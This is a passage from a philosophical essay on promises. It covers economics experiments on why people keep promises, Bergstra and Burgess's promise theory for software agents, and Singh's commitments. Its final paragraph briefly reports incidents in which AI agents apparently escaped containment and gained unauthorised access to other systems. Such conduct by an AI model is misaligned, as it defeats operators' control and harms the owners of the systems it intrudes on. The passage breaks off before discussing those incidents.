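The theories so far concern why Ruth ought to drive Daniel to the airport. Experimental economists have asked why people actually keep their promises, even when nobody can force them to and breaking them would not harm their reputation. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008) named the two main explanations. The expectation-based explanation is that Ruth gets up because she would feel guilty about disappointing Daniel, who is counting on her. The commitment-based explanation is that she gave her word and would dislike breaking it whatever Daniel expected. She may care about both.

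The expectations in question are predictions. Ruth's guilt would come from what she *thinks* Daniel predicts, so the experiments measure second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other people's beliefs.

### Guilt as a cost

The expectation-based explanation comes from *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg 2006), which tested it with a game for two anonymous players, A and B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A goes in, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. A then gets nothing if the die shows a one and $12 otherwise, which averages $10. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B kept the $14 or rolled a one. If both players care only about money, A expects B to keep the $14 and stays out, although both would get more on average if A went in and B rolled.

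Charness and Dufwenberg assume that many people are guilt averse, meaning they feel guilty to the extent that they think they are giving others less than those others expected. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling. B then thinks A expects 10τ dollars on average. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B's options are worth the following to her.

- Keeping the money: 14 − γ × 10τ
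- Rolling: 10

Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that B thinks A puts the chance of her rolling at 60 per cent. Keeping the money is worth 14 − 3 = 11 to her, so she keeps it. Now suppose she has promised to roll and thinks this has raised A's confidence to 90 per cent. Keeping the money is now worth 14 − 4.5 = 9.5, so she rolls. The promise has changed her choice even though she does not care about promises as such.

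Under the commitment-based explanation, breaking a promise instead makes the outcome worth less to B by a fixed amount. If that amount is 5, keeping the money after promising to roll is worth 9 to her, whatever she thinks A expects.

Charness and Dufwenberg ran 15 sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with 24 to 36 participants in each. In some sessions B could first send A a written message in her own words. After the players had chosen, B guessed what chance of Bs rolling the As who had gone in expected, and earned $5 for a good guess. According to Vanberg's summary, Bs who guessed higher were more likely to roll, with or without messages, and messages raised both the guesses and the rate of rolling. When Vanberg repeated the comparison in a similar game, communication raised the share who rolled from 51 to 74 per cent.

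*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind version of the experiment, designed to rule out the possibility that Bs kept their promises only because the experimenters might find out what they had done. The data were statistically indistinguishable from those of the original experiment.

In a follow-up, *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send only a bare promise, with no other words. Players then behaved much as they did when they could send nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the commitment-based explanation, because someone who sends a bare promise has still promised. But players may not have felt that they were giving their word when they sent a sentence supplied by the experimenters.

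The original experiment could not establish whether promises or higher second-order beliefs made people roll, because the two occurred together. A player who already intends to roll may also assume that others can guess this, in which case her intention explains her second-order belief, not the reverse.

### Facing someone else's promisee

Vanberg separated the effects of promises and expectations by switching partners. Suppose Ruth has promised Daniel a lift, but on Friday morning she finds a stranger waiting instead. Another neighbour promised the stranger a lift and has not come. The stranger thinks Ruth is that neighbour's driver and is as confident of a lift as Daniel would have been. Ruth should be as willing to drive the stranger as Daniel if she cares only about not disappointing people. She has less reason to if she cares about keeping her word, because she promised the stranger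 nothing.

The experiment had 192 students in Jena play six sessions of eight rounds each. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll. The computer then made one member of each pair the "dictator", who alone chose between rolling and keeping the money, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. Half the dictators got a new partner, whose earlier conversation they could read. Recipients knew a switch was possible but never learned whether it had happened, so their expectations could not depend on it.

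Dictators who had promised to roll did so in 73 per cent of cases when they kept their original partner, but in only 54 per cent when they were switched to a partner who had received someone else's promise. Yet the two groups had nearly the same second-order beliefs (beliefs about what their partner expected), at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the new partner had received no promise, dictators who had promised rolled almost as often, in 52 per cent of cases, although they knew that these partners expected less.

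One objection is that switched dictators have neither made a promise to their new partner nor talked to them, and dictators might be kinder to someone they have talked to. Vanberg's figures provide some evidence against this. Dictators who had chatted without making a promise, and who kept their partner, rolled in only 52 per cent of cases. But they had chosen not to promise, so they may have been less generous to begin with.

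Vanberg does not deny that people keep promises to avoid guilt, but the disagreement is about what makes them feel guilty. On the expectation-based explanation, people feel guilty when they cause an outcome that conflicts with what others thought would happen, while on the commitment-based explanation, they feel guilty when they act contrary to what they ought to do. This is close to the difference between disappointing a predictive expectation and failing to meet a normative one.

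### Changing the expectation and leaving the promise alone

A dictator might reasonably feel responsible only for expectations that she raised herself. Ruth, for example, did not encourage the stranger to wait on the pavement. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, call this conditional guilt aversion, meaning that promisors care about promisees' expectations only when their own promise supports them. If this is right, Vanberg's dictators could have treated their original partners better because of expectations they had raised themselves after all.

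To test the idea, Ederer and Stremitzer kept each promisor paired with the same promisee and varied what the promisee could expect. A dictator first sent a message, and the recipient then decided whether to stay in the game. Next, both learned whether a random device was "reliable", which gave the dictator a five in six chance of being able to keep her promise, or "unreliable", which gave her a one in six chance. Only the dictator then learned whether she could keep it. If she performed in full, she received $10 and the recipient $12. If she did nothing, she received $14 and the recipient nothing. She could also perform in part.

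If the recipient was sure the dictator would keep her promise in full whenever she could, he expected $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The dictator made the same promise with both devices, and in the cases that mattered she knew she could keep it. A fixed aversion to breaking her word would therefore have the same effect with either device.

Dictators performed more when the device was reliable, and the difference came mainly from those who had made a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer also estimated how guilt averse each person was. Slightly less than half showed no guilt aversion, and its strength varied considerably among the rest.

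This is good evidence that expectations influence people who have promised. It doesn't show that the promise has no force of its own, because the experiment held the promise constant. Each dictator also made a choice for each device, which may have suggested to some that their choices should depend on the device.

Conditional guilt aversion is much like Scanlon's view that a promisor is answerable for an expectation she deliberately raised. It also resembles van Roojen's suggestion that the strength of a promisor's reason to keep her word might depend on how confident she has made the promisee, although van Roojen meant the strength of the reason itself, not how strongly it motivates her.

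### A seller who expects nothing

If conditional guilt aversion fully explained why people keep promises, they would not keep promises to someone who was sure they would break them. This situation is hard to create in a laboratory because experimenters cannot easily make a promisee expect nothing. *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) uses an imaginary case instead.

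The experiment had 783 participants, recruited online. Each read one of six versions of a story in which a seller offered them a product for $100, which they could collect after a trip. In the story, they either promised to buy it or said that they planned to but couldn't promise, and the seller put the chance that they would buy it at 0, 50 or 100 per cent. They then found the same product elsewhere for $85. Participants were asked how likely they were to buy it there. The main analysis included the 705 people who correctly answered some questions about the story, and the table shows the average likelihood of buying from the first seller.

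| | Seller expects 0% | Seller expects 50% | Seller expects 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 10% | 21% | 30% |
| Promise | 37% | 50% | 67% |

The left-hand column resembles the case of Harold, who thinks Hedda is almost certain to break her promise. Participants were much more likely to say they would go back to the first seller if they had promised, even when the seller was sure they wouldn't. Mischkowski and colleagues estimate the effect of the promise itself at 26 percentage points. They also found that when buyers had expressly declined to promise, they were 20 points more likely to say they would go back if the seller was certain they would than if the seller expected nothing.

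Finally, expectations mattered more to people who had promised. The same change in the seller's confidence added about 9 points more with a promise than without one. This result is the least secure of the three, because it was significant at the 5 per cent level in the main analysis but only at the 10 per cent level in a test that made weaker statistical assumptions.

Participants received a dollar whatever they answered, so it cost them nothing to say they would pay the extra $15. A general desire to sound honourable would raise the figures in every version, so it could not by itself explain the differences. But that desire might be stronger among people who have just read that they made a promise. The study also compared promising with refusing to promise, so part of the 26-point difference may come from buyers feeling that their refusal left them free not to pay.

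The averages might hide differences between people. Mischkowski and colleagues call people Kantian if they keep promises whatever the promisee expects, Compassionate if they care about others' expectations whether or not they have promised, and Scanlonian if they care about expectations only after promising. In pilot data, where each participant answered all six versions, 62 per cent gave answers that fitted the model. Of these, 75 per cent were at least partly Kantian, 58 per cent at least partly Compassionate and 39 per cent at least partly Scanlonian, while 22 per cent showed all three dispositions.

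### Why the results seemed to conflict

By 2018, experiments had supported both the view that people keep promises because they gave their word and the view that they do so to avoid disappointing the promisee's expectations. *Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) argued that these experiments had tested different things. Charness and Dufwenberg had observed promises and beliefs without controlling either. Vanberg had controlled whether the person dividing the money was paired with the person she had made a promise to, but had not varied what that promisee expected. Ederer and Stremitzer had varied expectations but had not separated promisors from their promisees.

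Di Bartolomeo and colleagues tried to do both with 192 students in Rome. They used Vanberg's game but told players that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 per cent. A recipient should be more confident in a promise when the person who made it will probably be the one to choose. Promisors' second-order beliefs shifted as intended, averaging 0.80 when a switch was unlikely and 0.66 when it was likely.

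Promisors who kept their original partner were no more likely to roll when the recipient expected more. They rolled in 51 per cent of those cases and in 58 per cent of cases when the recipient expected less, which is not a significant difference. Dufwenberg had helped to propose the expectation-based explanation, but the most important comparison in his own study did not support it.

The results fit the commitment-based explanation only somewhat better. When a switch was likely, promisors rolled much more often for their own promisee (58 per cent) than for someone else's (28 per cent). When a switch was unlikely, the rates were 51 and 47 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Oddly, promisors seemed to respond to expectations only when they faced someone else's promisee.

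The failure to find an effect of expectations on promisors is weaker evidence than it looks. In the utility function above, B rolls if 10γτ is greater than 4, which requires γ to be above 0.50 when τ is 0.80 and above about 0.61 when τ is 0.66. If every promisor held the average belief, the change would affect only those whose sensitivity to guilt, γ, lay between 0.50 and 0.61. Ederer and Stremitzer's device could move the recipient's expected payoff from $2 to $10, which should affect many more people.

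The statistical test could also easily miss a real effect. Players in the same session meet different partners and may influence one another, so the researchers compared session averages, and there were only six sessions. With so few, the test reaches the 5 per cent level only if the difference goes the same way in every session, or if the one exception is the smallest difference of the six. An effect that passes is therefore fairly consistent across sessions. Vanberg used the same kind of test, also on six sessions.

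### One-sided promises and agreements

A later experiment reversed Vanberg's result. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) added partner switching to Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which only B sends a message and A then decides whether to go in. The experiment had eight sessions with 226 students in Rome. The table shows how often players who had promised to roll did so in each experiment with partner switching.

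| Experiment | Original partner | New partner who had received a promise | New partner who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 25% chance of a switch | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 75% chance of a switch | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, one-sided messages | 74% | 70% | 59% |

In the experiment with one-sided messages, players rolled almost as often for someone else's promisee as for their own, but significantly less often for a partner who had received no promise. The expectation-based explanation predicts this pattern.

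Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the difference lies in the kind of undertaking. Vanberg's students wrote back and forth before they knew who would be the dictator, so each could promise to roll on the understanding that the other would do the same. This looks like an informal agreement, and people may want to honour an agreement whatever the other side expects. In the original game, only B has anything to promise. The researchers acknowledge that students in Thuringia and Rome may have different norms, and that a full comparison would require running both designs in the same place.

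The games also differ in whether the recipient can act on the promise, which matters to philosophers. Vanberg's recipients do nothing after the conversation. In the one-sided game, a player gets to choose between rolling and keeping the money only if A has given up a safe payoff by going in, and an A who received a promise may have gone in because of it. Players may therefore feel they owe something to a person who has relied on a promise, even somebody else's. If so, part of what looks like a response to expectations may be a response to the risk A has taken.

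### Who chooses to promise

People who make promises may also be more trustworthy than people who don't. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, had 108 pairs of players in Tilburg play the original game, but delivered only half of the messages. When B's message did not arrive, both players knew it, so a promise in it could not have raised A's expectations. Among the Bs whose messages did not arrive, 39 per cent of those who had promised to roll still did so, compared with 11 per cent of those who had not. When the messages arrived, the figures were 59 and 45 per cent.

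Ismayilov and Potters concluded that promises commit people even if nobody receives them. But the players chose whether to promise, and those who did may have been more willing to roll anyway. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Ismayilov and Potters later argued, in the version published in 2016, that promises do not make people trustworthy and that one type of player is more likely to send them.

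The one-sided game gives this some support. Players who had made a promise rolled in 59 per cent of cases even when paired with a new partner who had received no promise, whereas players who had made no promise rolled in 29 to 39 per cent, depending on the partner. Selection of this kind cannot explain Vanberg's main result, because he compared promisors with other promisors. It also cannot explain the effect of the promise in the imaginary purchase, because the researchers decided who had promised.

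### From motives to obligations

Together, the experiments make it hard to argue that people treat promises only as a way of raising expectations. The clearest evidence is that people say they would keep a promise to a seller who is sure they will break it, but they were asked about an imaginary case. Evidence from real choices is mixed, and some of it suggests that expectations matter a good deal to people who have promised.

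These experiments don't settle whether promises bind without expectations, because they concern people's motives. Scanlon could say that buyers who return to the doubtful seller feel bound when they are not. Owens could say that dictators who kept their word less often when the device was unreliable gave too little weight to an obligation that had not changed. In the 2018 experiment by Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 42 per cent of promisors who kept their original partner broke their promise when a switch was likely, but those promises may still have bound them.

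The experiments also do not directly measure what people believe they owe. A buyer may return to the first seller because he likes to think of himself as reliable, even if he does not think going elsewhere would wrong the seller. Another may be convinced that it would, but still go elsewhere to save $15. Philosophers who appeal to ordinary judgements about Harold or the Profligate Pal would need to know whether people think the promisee could justly complain.

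The evidence bears more directly on a factual assumption in the circularity objection, that Daniel has no reason to be confident in Ruth unless she already has an obligation. In the imaginary purchase, promisors were 37 per cent likely to perform for a seller who expected nothing, 50 per cent likely for one who put the chance at 50 per cent, and 67 per cent likely for one who was certain. If people really behaved like this, a seller who knew it could estimate the chance accurately only by putting it at about 50 per cent. Without a promise, the accurate estimate would be about 13 per cent. A promise would therefore give the seller a reason to be more confident, even if the seller was not confident beforehand.

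This helps Scanlon explain how promisees come to expect performance, but perhaps not in a way he would welcome. If buyers think their word alone obliges them, and so go back even to a seller who doesn't expect them to, then on Principle F they are mistaken. A seller's confidence that buyers will return would then be reasonable partly because promisors hold a false belief about what they owe.

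## A theory of promises without obligations for artificial agents

A seller can have some confidence in a buyer who has promised to come back, because people often feel bound by their word. Ordinary computer programs don't feel bound, but they still rely on one another. A payroll program may skip copying its own files, for example, because a backup service is due to copy them overnight. Jan Bergstra is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, and Mark Burgess developed CFEngine, a program that configures computers across a network. They think that ordinary programs can make promises to each other, and that engineers can understand these promises without any notion of promissory obligation.

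Promise theory describes a system of autonomous agents by the intentions they publish and the trust those intentions earn. "Intention" and "trust" can mean something very simple here. A program's intention may be a line in its configuration file, and its trust in another program may be a stored number.

### Promises as published intentions

Bergstra and Burgess define an intention as a description of some behaviour, goal or state of affairs that an agent contemplates and would prefer to bring about. It becomes a commitment when the agent settles on it, and lasts until the agent achieves it or something overrules it. An agent can have either without telling anyone. Someone who sees a gadget in a shop window but loses interest when she reads the price had only an intention. If the price is good but the shop is shut, she may commit to coming back.

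A promise is an *apparent* intention that the promisor has expressed and documented within a scope that includes somebody else. The scope is the set of agents who know about the promise, typically the promisor and any witnesses. Observers cannot see whether the intention is real, so a lie counts as a promise too. Bergstra and Burgess call a promise a deception if the promisor is secretly committed to something incompatible with what she announced.

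The promisee doesn't have to be in scope. If someone plans a surprise party for a friend and mentions it to a third person, then on this definition she has made the friend a promise, although the friend knows nothing about it. Ruth would likewise have made Daniel a promise if she had told only his sister that she would drive him. Most philosophers would say she had promised Daniel nothing, because there was no uptake on his part.

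The definition also covers promises about the past ("I promise that I fed your cat") and promises by objects. The coloured bands on a resistor, an electronic component, count as a promise that its resistance is 500 ohms to within 5 per cent. In such cases we are to imagine an intelligent agent making the promise on the object's behalf. Most people would call many of these promises statements, labels or forecasts, and Bergstra and Burgess accept such departures from ordinary usage in a technical theory.

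Agents assess a promise after it is made. An assessment is an agent's subjective statement about whether an intention was fulfilled, so two agents can assess the same promise differently. If the backup service finishes at five past three instead of three o'clock, the payroll program may count the promise as broken while another program in scope counts it as kept. Each agent then updates its trust in the promisor, and agents can exchange these updates, which gives the promisor a reputation among agents that have never dealt with it.

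### What non-obligationism denies

Bergstra and Burgess present their theory as an alternative to a view they call obligationism, which holds that promises are characterised by a unique capacity to create an obligation for the promisor, and that this obligation fully captures the content of the promise. They distinguish several ways of rejecting this view.

- Non-obligationism says only that obligationism is false.
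- Strong non-obligationism adds that we can explain what a promise is without using the concept of an obligation.
- Restricted strong non-obligationism says that we can do this for a large class of promises, though not for all. Bergstra and Burgess adopt this version.

Plain non-obligationism is easy to accept. Scanlon could accept it, because he thinks people can give binding assurances without promising, so promises are not the only acts that can create obligations. He could even accept much of the strong version. We can describe Ruth as assuring Daniel that she will come, and separately use Principle F to show that she is now obliged to. The strong version conflicts with normative power accounts, on which a promisor communicates an intention to bind herself, because nobody can explain that intention without mentioning obligation.

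None of these versions implies that promises do not bind. Bergstra and Burgess say they do not deny that promissory obligations exist. They allow that every promise has an obligation connected with it, though the obligation may be empty. They describe their theory as a branch of the expectation account that studies how a broken promise affects future trust and leaves aside whether disappointing an expectation is *wrong*. They even suggest reading the Korns' claim about Tonga as evidence that a human community can manage with promises of this kind.

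In *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, Bergstra and Burgess (2014) suggest that the special status of promissory obligations is of little use among artificial agents. They add that engineers who use promises to specify a system of such agents can leave out obligations. They do not extend this to people, for whom they regard obligations as "a fact of life".

### The reasons for leaving obligation out

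One reason Bergstra and Burgess leave out obligations is autonomy. They hold that promising is unproblematic among autonomous agents but obliging is not, because an agent that imposes an obligation on another may impair the other's autonomy. In practice, if the payroll program sends the backup service a command, the service may be switched off, overloaded or configured to refuse. An engineer who wants to know what the service will do therefore learns more from what it promises about its own behaviour than from the commands other programs have sent it.

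This is a good reason to be wary of designing a system around commands, but promissory obligations are not commands. Ruth is obliged to drive Daniel only because she chose to promise, so the obligation came from her own autonomy. Bergstra and Burgess concede that the objection depends on a conception of obligation that may be questioned.

Bergstra and Burgess also argue that promises are under local control. A promise has a single source, which has the information it needs to resolve conflicts among its own promises. Before the backup service promises space to a second client, it can check how much it has already promised to the first. Obligations, in contrast, may come from many sources. If the finance department requires the service to keep old files for seven years and the privacy office requires it to delete them after two, the service cannot resolve the conflict alone. Bergstra and Burgess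 conclude that obligations can be inconsistent while promises cannot, but they qualify this by saying that consistency can be checked only at the source.

The qualification matters because a promisor can fail to check, or can check and still promise the same disk space twice. The comparison is again between promises and obligations that others impose. Obligations that arise from the service's own promises come from the same single source as the promises, so they are just as easy to check. The argument therefore favours systems in which agents take on their own duties over systems in which others impose duties on them, but it doesn't favour systems without duties.

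The reason that applies most directly to machines is that computers "cannot feel ethical responsibility". Bergstra and Burgess infer that reducing promises to obligations is neither philosophically satisfactory nor technically correct for computers. The premise is plausible for a backup service. But feelings of responsibility help move people to keep promises, and someone can have an obligation without being moved by it. A man who never feels guilty still owes his neighbour the lift he promised, and a company can owe money under a contract although it has no feelings.

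There may be better grounds for saying that a backup service owes nothing to anyone. Perhaps only an agent that can understand a complaint, or recognise a reason to make amends, can have a moral obligation. Anyone making this argument would have to specify which capacity obligation requires and then determine which artificial agents have it. A resistor certainly doesn't, but a much more capable system might.

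Finally, Bergstra and Burgess argue that promises are simpler and more practical than obligations, and they recommend not using obligations to coordinate agents when a mechanism based on promises is available. This may well be good engineering advice, but it doesn't settle any moral question. A bank can use incomes and payment histories to predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages. Its model has no variable for the duty to repay, but the borrowers still owe the money. Donald Regan complained that defenders of normative powers infer that a power exists from the fact that it would be good to have. It would be a similar mistake to infer that an obligation doesn't exist from the fact that a model works well without it.

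### Trust that depends on a record

If agents don't rely on each other's sense of duty, they need another basis for confidence. Bergstra and Burgess separate two judgements that an agent makes about a promise. Credibility concerns whether an agent of this kind could keep such a promise. A human who promises to fly like a bird is not credible, however honest she is. Trust concerns whether this particular agent will keep it, and depends largely on past behaviour.

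In one of their examples, a user rates a consultant from −2 (strong distrust) to 2 (strong trust) and installs the programs the consultant recommends only while the rating is above 0. The rating starts at 1. The consultant promises that a program will suit a certain task, but the program fails, so the rating drops to 0 and the user ignores the next recommendation. In another version, the user has also installed a second recommended program, which works before the first one fails. The rating rises to 2 and then falls only to 1, so the user accepts the recommendation they ignored in the first version, and that program works too. Whether the user benefits from that program depends on the order in which the successes and failures happen to come.

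A hypothetical example shows how much an agent can decide using only a record of kept and broken promises. It uses a standard statistical rule for updating probabilities, which is not Bergstra and Burgess's. Each evening, the backup service promises to copy the payroll program's files by three in the morning. If the payroll program relies on this promise, it saves 10 units of computing time when the service keeps it and loses 20 when the service breaks it. If it makes its own copy, it neither gains nor loses.

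Suppose the payroll program begins by treating every possible rate of promise-keeping as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *k* kept and *b* broken promises, its estimate of the chance *p* that the service will keep the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + *b* + 2). With 8 kept and 2 broken, this is 9/12, or 0.75. The expected gain from relying on the service exceeds the expected loss if 10*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above 2/3.

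| Record | Chance that the service keeps the next promise | Average result of relying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kept, 2 broken | 9/12 = 0.75 | gain of 2.5 |
| 8 kept, 3 broken | 9/13 ≈ 0.69 | gain of about 0.8 |
| 8 kept, 4 broken | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 | loss of about 0.7 |

The payroll program should still rely on the service after one more breach, but should stop after two. It can work this out from a predictive expectation alone, without considering whether the service owes it a copy. When the service fails, the program relies on it less instead of demanding an apology.

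The method also avoids the circularity objection. Daniel seemed to need Ruth's obligation as a reason to expect her to come, whereas the payroll program relies on what the service has done before. Hume's farmers could use the same method if they had dealt with each other often enough. The method helps less when a promisor has no history, or when its history is a poor guide to the present case. An agent that adapts its behaviour could build up a good record on promises that are easy to keep and then break a more demanding one. Bergstra and Burgess reduce this danger by letting agents keep separate levels of trust for different types of promise.

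Lost trust can also be hard to regain. Once the payroll program stops relying on the service, it may stop observing whether the service keeps its promises, so its estimate stays at 0.64 even if somebody has repaired the fault. One more success would raise the estimate only to 10/15, the point at which relying and not relying are equally good. The program would need reports of two successes, perhaps from another client, before relying on the service again became the better choice.

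### Releases have to go into the record

Suppose the record stands at 8 promises kept and 2 broken, and the payroll program doesn't run on two public holidays. On each holiday it notifies the service that no copy is needed, and the service makes none. If the log shows only whether a copy arrived, these nights look like two more breaches. The estimate falls to 0.64, and the payroll program stops relying on the service, even though the service broke no promise on either night.

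Counting the two nights as kept promises would raise the estimate to 11/14, or about 0.79. That is too generous, because those nights don't show how the service behaves when somebody needs it. It is more sensible to leave them out and keep the estimate at 0.75, but the payroll program can do this only if the log records that it released the service.

Withdrawing a promise is different from being released from it. If the service announces at midnight that it will make no copy tonight, it has given notice, but that night should still count in its record. Otherwise it could keep a perfect record by withdrawing every promise that became inconvenient. The log therefore has to show who ended each promise. Ruth's call on Wednesday is a withdrawal, while Daniel's telling her not to come is a release.

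Bergstra and Burgess's life-cycle for promises does not include release by the promisee. A promise ends when the promisor keeps it, breaks it or withdraws it, or when it becomes outdated. They could add release by having the service promise to copy the files *unless the payroll program says otherwise*. If the program told it not to copy them on a public holiday, the service would keep its promise by making no copy that day. Scanlon's Principle F uses a similar clause, and the amended promise does not require the service to have a moral duty. But it gives the payroll program's word an effect that the service's word does not have, which is much of what people mean when they say that the promisor owes something to the promisee.

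Failing to record a release can also cause the opposite error, because the promisor may go on to do something that nobody wants any more. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that serve a whole team, looking at both this error and that of dropping a promise when someone without the power to release it says to. Under their rule, only the person to whom the assistant made the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator's policy, can release it. A manager's rank alone does not give them this power. In most of the language models on which they tested it, a running log of commitments stopped the assistant from carrying out promises after a valid release.

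### Commitments with a debtor and a creditor

Wei and colleagues took their notion of a commitment from a tradition that treats release as one of the basic things agents can do. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh 1999) defines a commitment as a relation C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), in which a debtor *x* is committed to a creditor *y*, within a group *G*, to bringing about a condition *p*. In the running example, the service is the debtor, the payroll program is the creditor, the group is the company's network with its rules, and the condition is that a copy exists by three o'clock.

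For Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, a commitment always involves another party, whereas Bergstra and Burgess use the word for an intention that an agent has privately settled on. Singh lists six operations on commitments.

| Operation | Who can perform it | Effect in the backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Usually the debtor | The service becomes committed to making a copy |
| Discharge | The debtor | The service makes the copy |
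| Cancel | The debtor, subject to the group's policies | The service revokes its commitment |
| Release | The creditor or the group | The payroll program lets the service off |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another backup service takes over the commitment |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | The service is now committed to another program |

Singh distinguishes release from both discharge and cancellation because a release is neither a success nor a failure. The payroll program should have made the same distinction in its log.

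Singh's commitments also do not depend on what anyone believes. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, he imagines that Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. Bianca may not mean to supply it, and Alessia may suspect as much, but the commitment exists and Alessia can complain if Bianca doesn't honour it. For Bergstra and Burgess, a promise from an agent that nobody trusts is still a promise but is worth nothing, whereas on Singh's account a promisee who distrusts the promiser still has grounds for complaint, as Harold does when he expects Hedda to gossip.

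Singh, too, uses the example of a missed lift to the airport. A trustworthy friend promises him a lift but doesn't arrive, because he forgot or had an emergency. Singh says the friend has violated his commitment, even if the circumstances excuse him. An observer can judge this without knowing what the friend intended, which helps when different companies have built the agents and nobody can inspect all of them.

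Singh's debtors are freer than Ruth in one respect. He thinks an agent should be able to cancel its commitments at will, since a system of autonomous agents can regulate bad behaviour but cannot simply prevent it. The group then decides on the consequences. For example, eBay may impose no penalty on a seller who cancels and refunds the buyer because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but may penalise one who cancels because the price has gone up. The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who debated these questions with Singh for nearly two decades, wanted tighter limits on cancelling and thought that a creditor must accept a commitment before it exists.

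Penalties can make it worthwhile to rely on a service whose record alone would not justify it. If the company's rules make the service pay the payroll program 15 units for every breach, a breach costs the program 5 units instead of 20. Relying on the service is then worthwhile whenever the chance of performance is above 1/3, so the payroll program can keep using it when that chance is 0.64. Bergstra and Burgess could describe the payment as a further conditional promise by the service. But the payroll program would then need a reason to trust that promise too, unless something other than the service's goodwill secured it.

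Singh lists several differences between commitments and obligations. Agents can delegate, assign and release commitments, each commitment belongs to an organisational setting, and a commitment arises from the debtor's own communications, while anyone designing a system can insert obligations by fiat. He also says that obligations have a moral connotation that commitments lack. Even so, he holds that an active commitment corresponds to a directed obligation. In Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, a practical commitment is one agent's "being obliged to another to bring about a condition". (A dialectical commitment is a stand on what is true, which covers Bergstra and Burgess's promise that somebody fed the cat.)

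Singh therefore keeps the structure of promissory obligation and drops its moral force. This suggests that Bergstra and Burgess ask artificial agents to give up more than they need to. Even if a backup service has no moral duties, a system can usefully record which agent must do what for which other agent, and who can cancel the commitment. Engineers still build such records. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one for agents that delegate work to each other. The record lists the requested outcome, the commitment's current stage and each party's responsibilities at that stage.

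### A debt rewritten as a bundle of promises

Bergstra and Burgess could reply that such records are themselves only patterns of promises. They defend this kind of reduction for debts, using the example of a provider who sells one-hour sessions at a fixed price. Suppose the price is €50. The provider and a client make the following promises.

1. The provider offers sessions at €50 each, payable after delivery.
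2. The client promises to take two sessions and to pay for them within a week of the second, once a written request for payment has arrived.
3. The provider promises to hold the sessions at two particular times.
4. The client promises to turn up at those times.

According to Bergstra and Burgess, none of these promises obliges the client to pay €100. The client has to pay only after using both sessions. They say the client can most simply understand this obligation as a bundle of promises by the *provider*. If the client pays on time, the provider will send no more requests. If the client doesn't pay, the provider will send another request, with its costs and a penalty added. If the client still hasn't paid after a fixed period, the provider will sell the claim at a discount to someone who will try to collect the money.

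They think looking for a deeper sense of obligation is pointless, because the client may meanwhile be complaining that the sessions made things worse and asking the provider to waive the bill or even pay compensation.

The bundle fairly describes what happens to people who don't pay, but being chased for a debt is different from owing it. Suppose the provider confuses two names and sends the bill, with the same three promises, to a man who has never had a session. He can expect the same letters and the same debt collector, but he owes nothing. Or suppose the provider loses all its records after the second session and never asks for the money. The client still owes for the sessions she used, although nobody will pursue her.

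Bergstra and Burgess can point out that they mean only bundles that arise as a side effect of earlier promises, and that the man with the wrong name made no earlier promises. This deals with his case, but it relies on the history that the bundle was supposed to make unnecessary. The client owes €100 because she agreed to the price and took the sessions, and what the provider will do if she refuses to pay is a consequence of that debt.

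Two of Bergstra and Burgess's own examples make the problem clearer. Both are demands that they say make perfect sense between autonomous agents. In the first, the recipient must pay 50 bitcoins within a week or have its websites attacked for a fortnight by 10,000 hijacked computers. In the second, the recipient must pay €10,000 to settle a debt. Anyone who refuses either demand may expect trouble, but the first recipient is a victim of extortion, while the second may simply have failed to pay a bill. Bergstra and Burgess describe unfairness only through changes in trust and respect, so they could say that onlookers will think less of the extortionist. But onlookers would presumably think less of him because the victim owes him nothing.

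The client's complaint about poor service doesn't support the reduction either. If she argues that the provider should waive the bill because the sessions were useless, she and the provider disagree about whether she still owes €100, even though they may agree about what letters she will get if she doesn't pay.

We also learn little from the example about the obligation that most resembles Ruth's. The client promised to turn up. If she stays at home for both sessions, she has used nothing, so on Bergstra and Burgess's account she doesn't have to pay for them. But the provider has kept two hours free, as a doctor does for a patient who misses an appointment, and it is natural to think she owed him her attendance, or at least a call in time for him to find another client.

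They recognise one kind of promise that creates an obligation no pattern of promises captures, such as a witness's promise in court to tell the truth. They find it remarkable that even this obligation comes about through a promise, and take this as a sign that promises come before obligations. Because of such cases, they defend only the restricted form of non-obligationism.

It is hard to see why the witness should be an exception if the client isn't. A court could issue a bundle much like the provider's, promising to leave the witness alone if she tells the truth and to prosecute her for perjury if she is caught lying. Bergstra and Burgess evidently think this would omit something about what she has to do. If so, the provider's bundle seems to omit the same thing about the client.

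### Who answers for what an agent does

Questions about debts and damages are harder to ignore when an artificial agent harms someone outside the system. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) applies promise theory to recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly escaped containment and gained unauthorised access to other systems. He starts from the principle that no agent can promise on behalf of another. He means this as a claim about causes, since an autonomous agent controls only its own behaviour.

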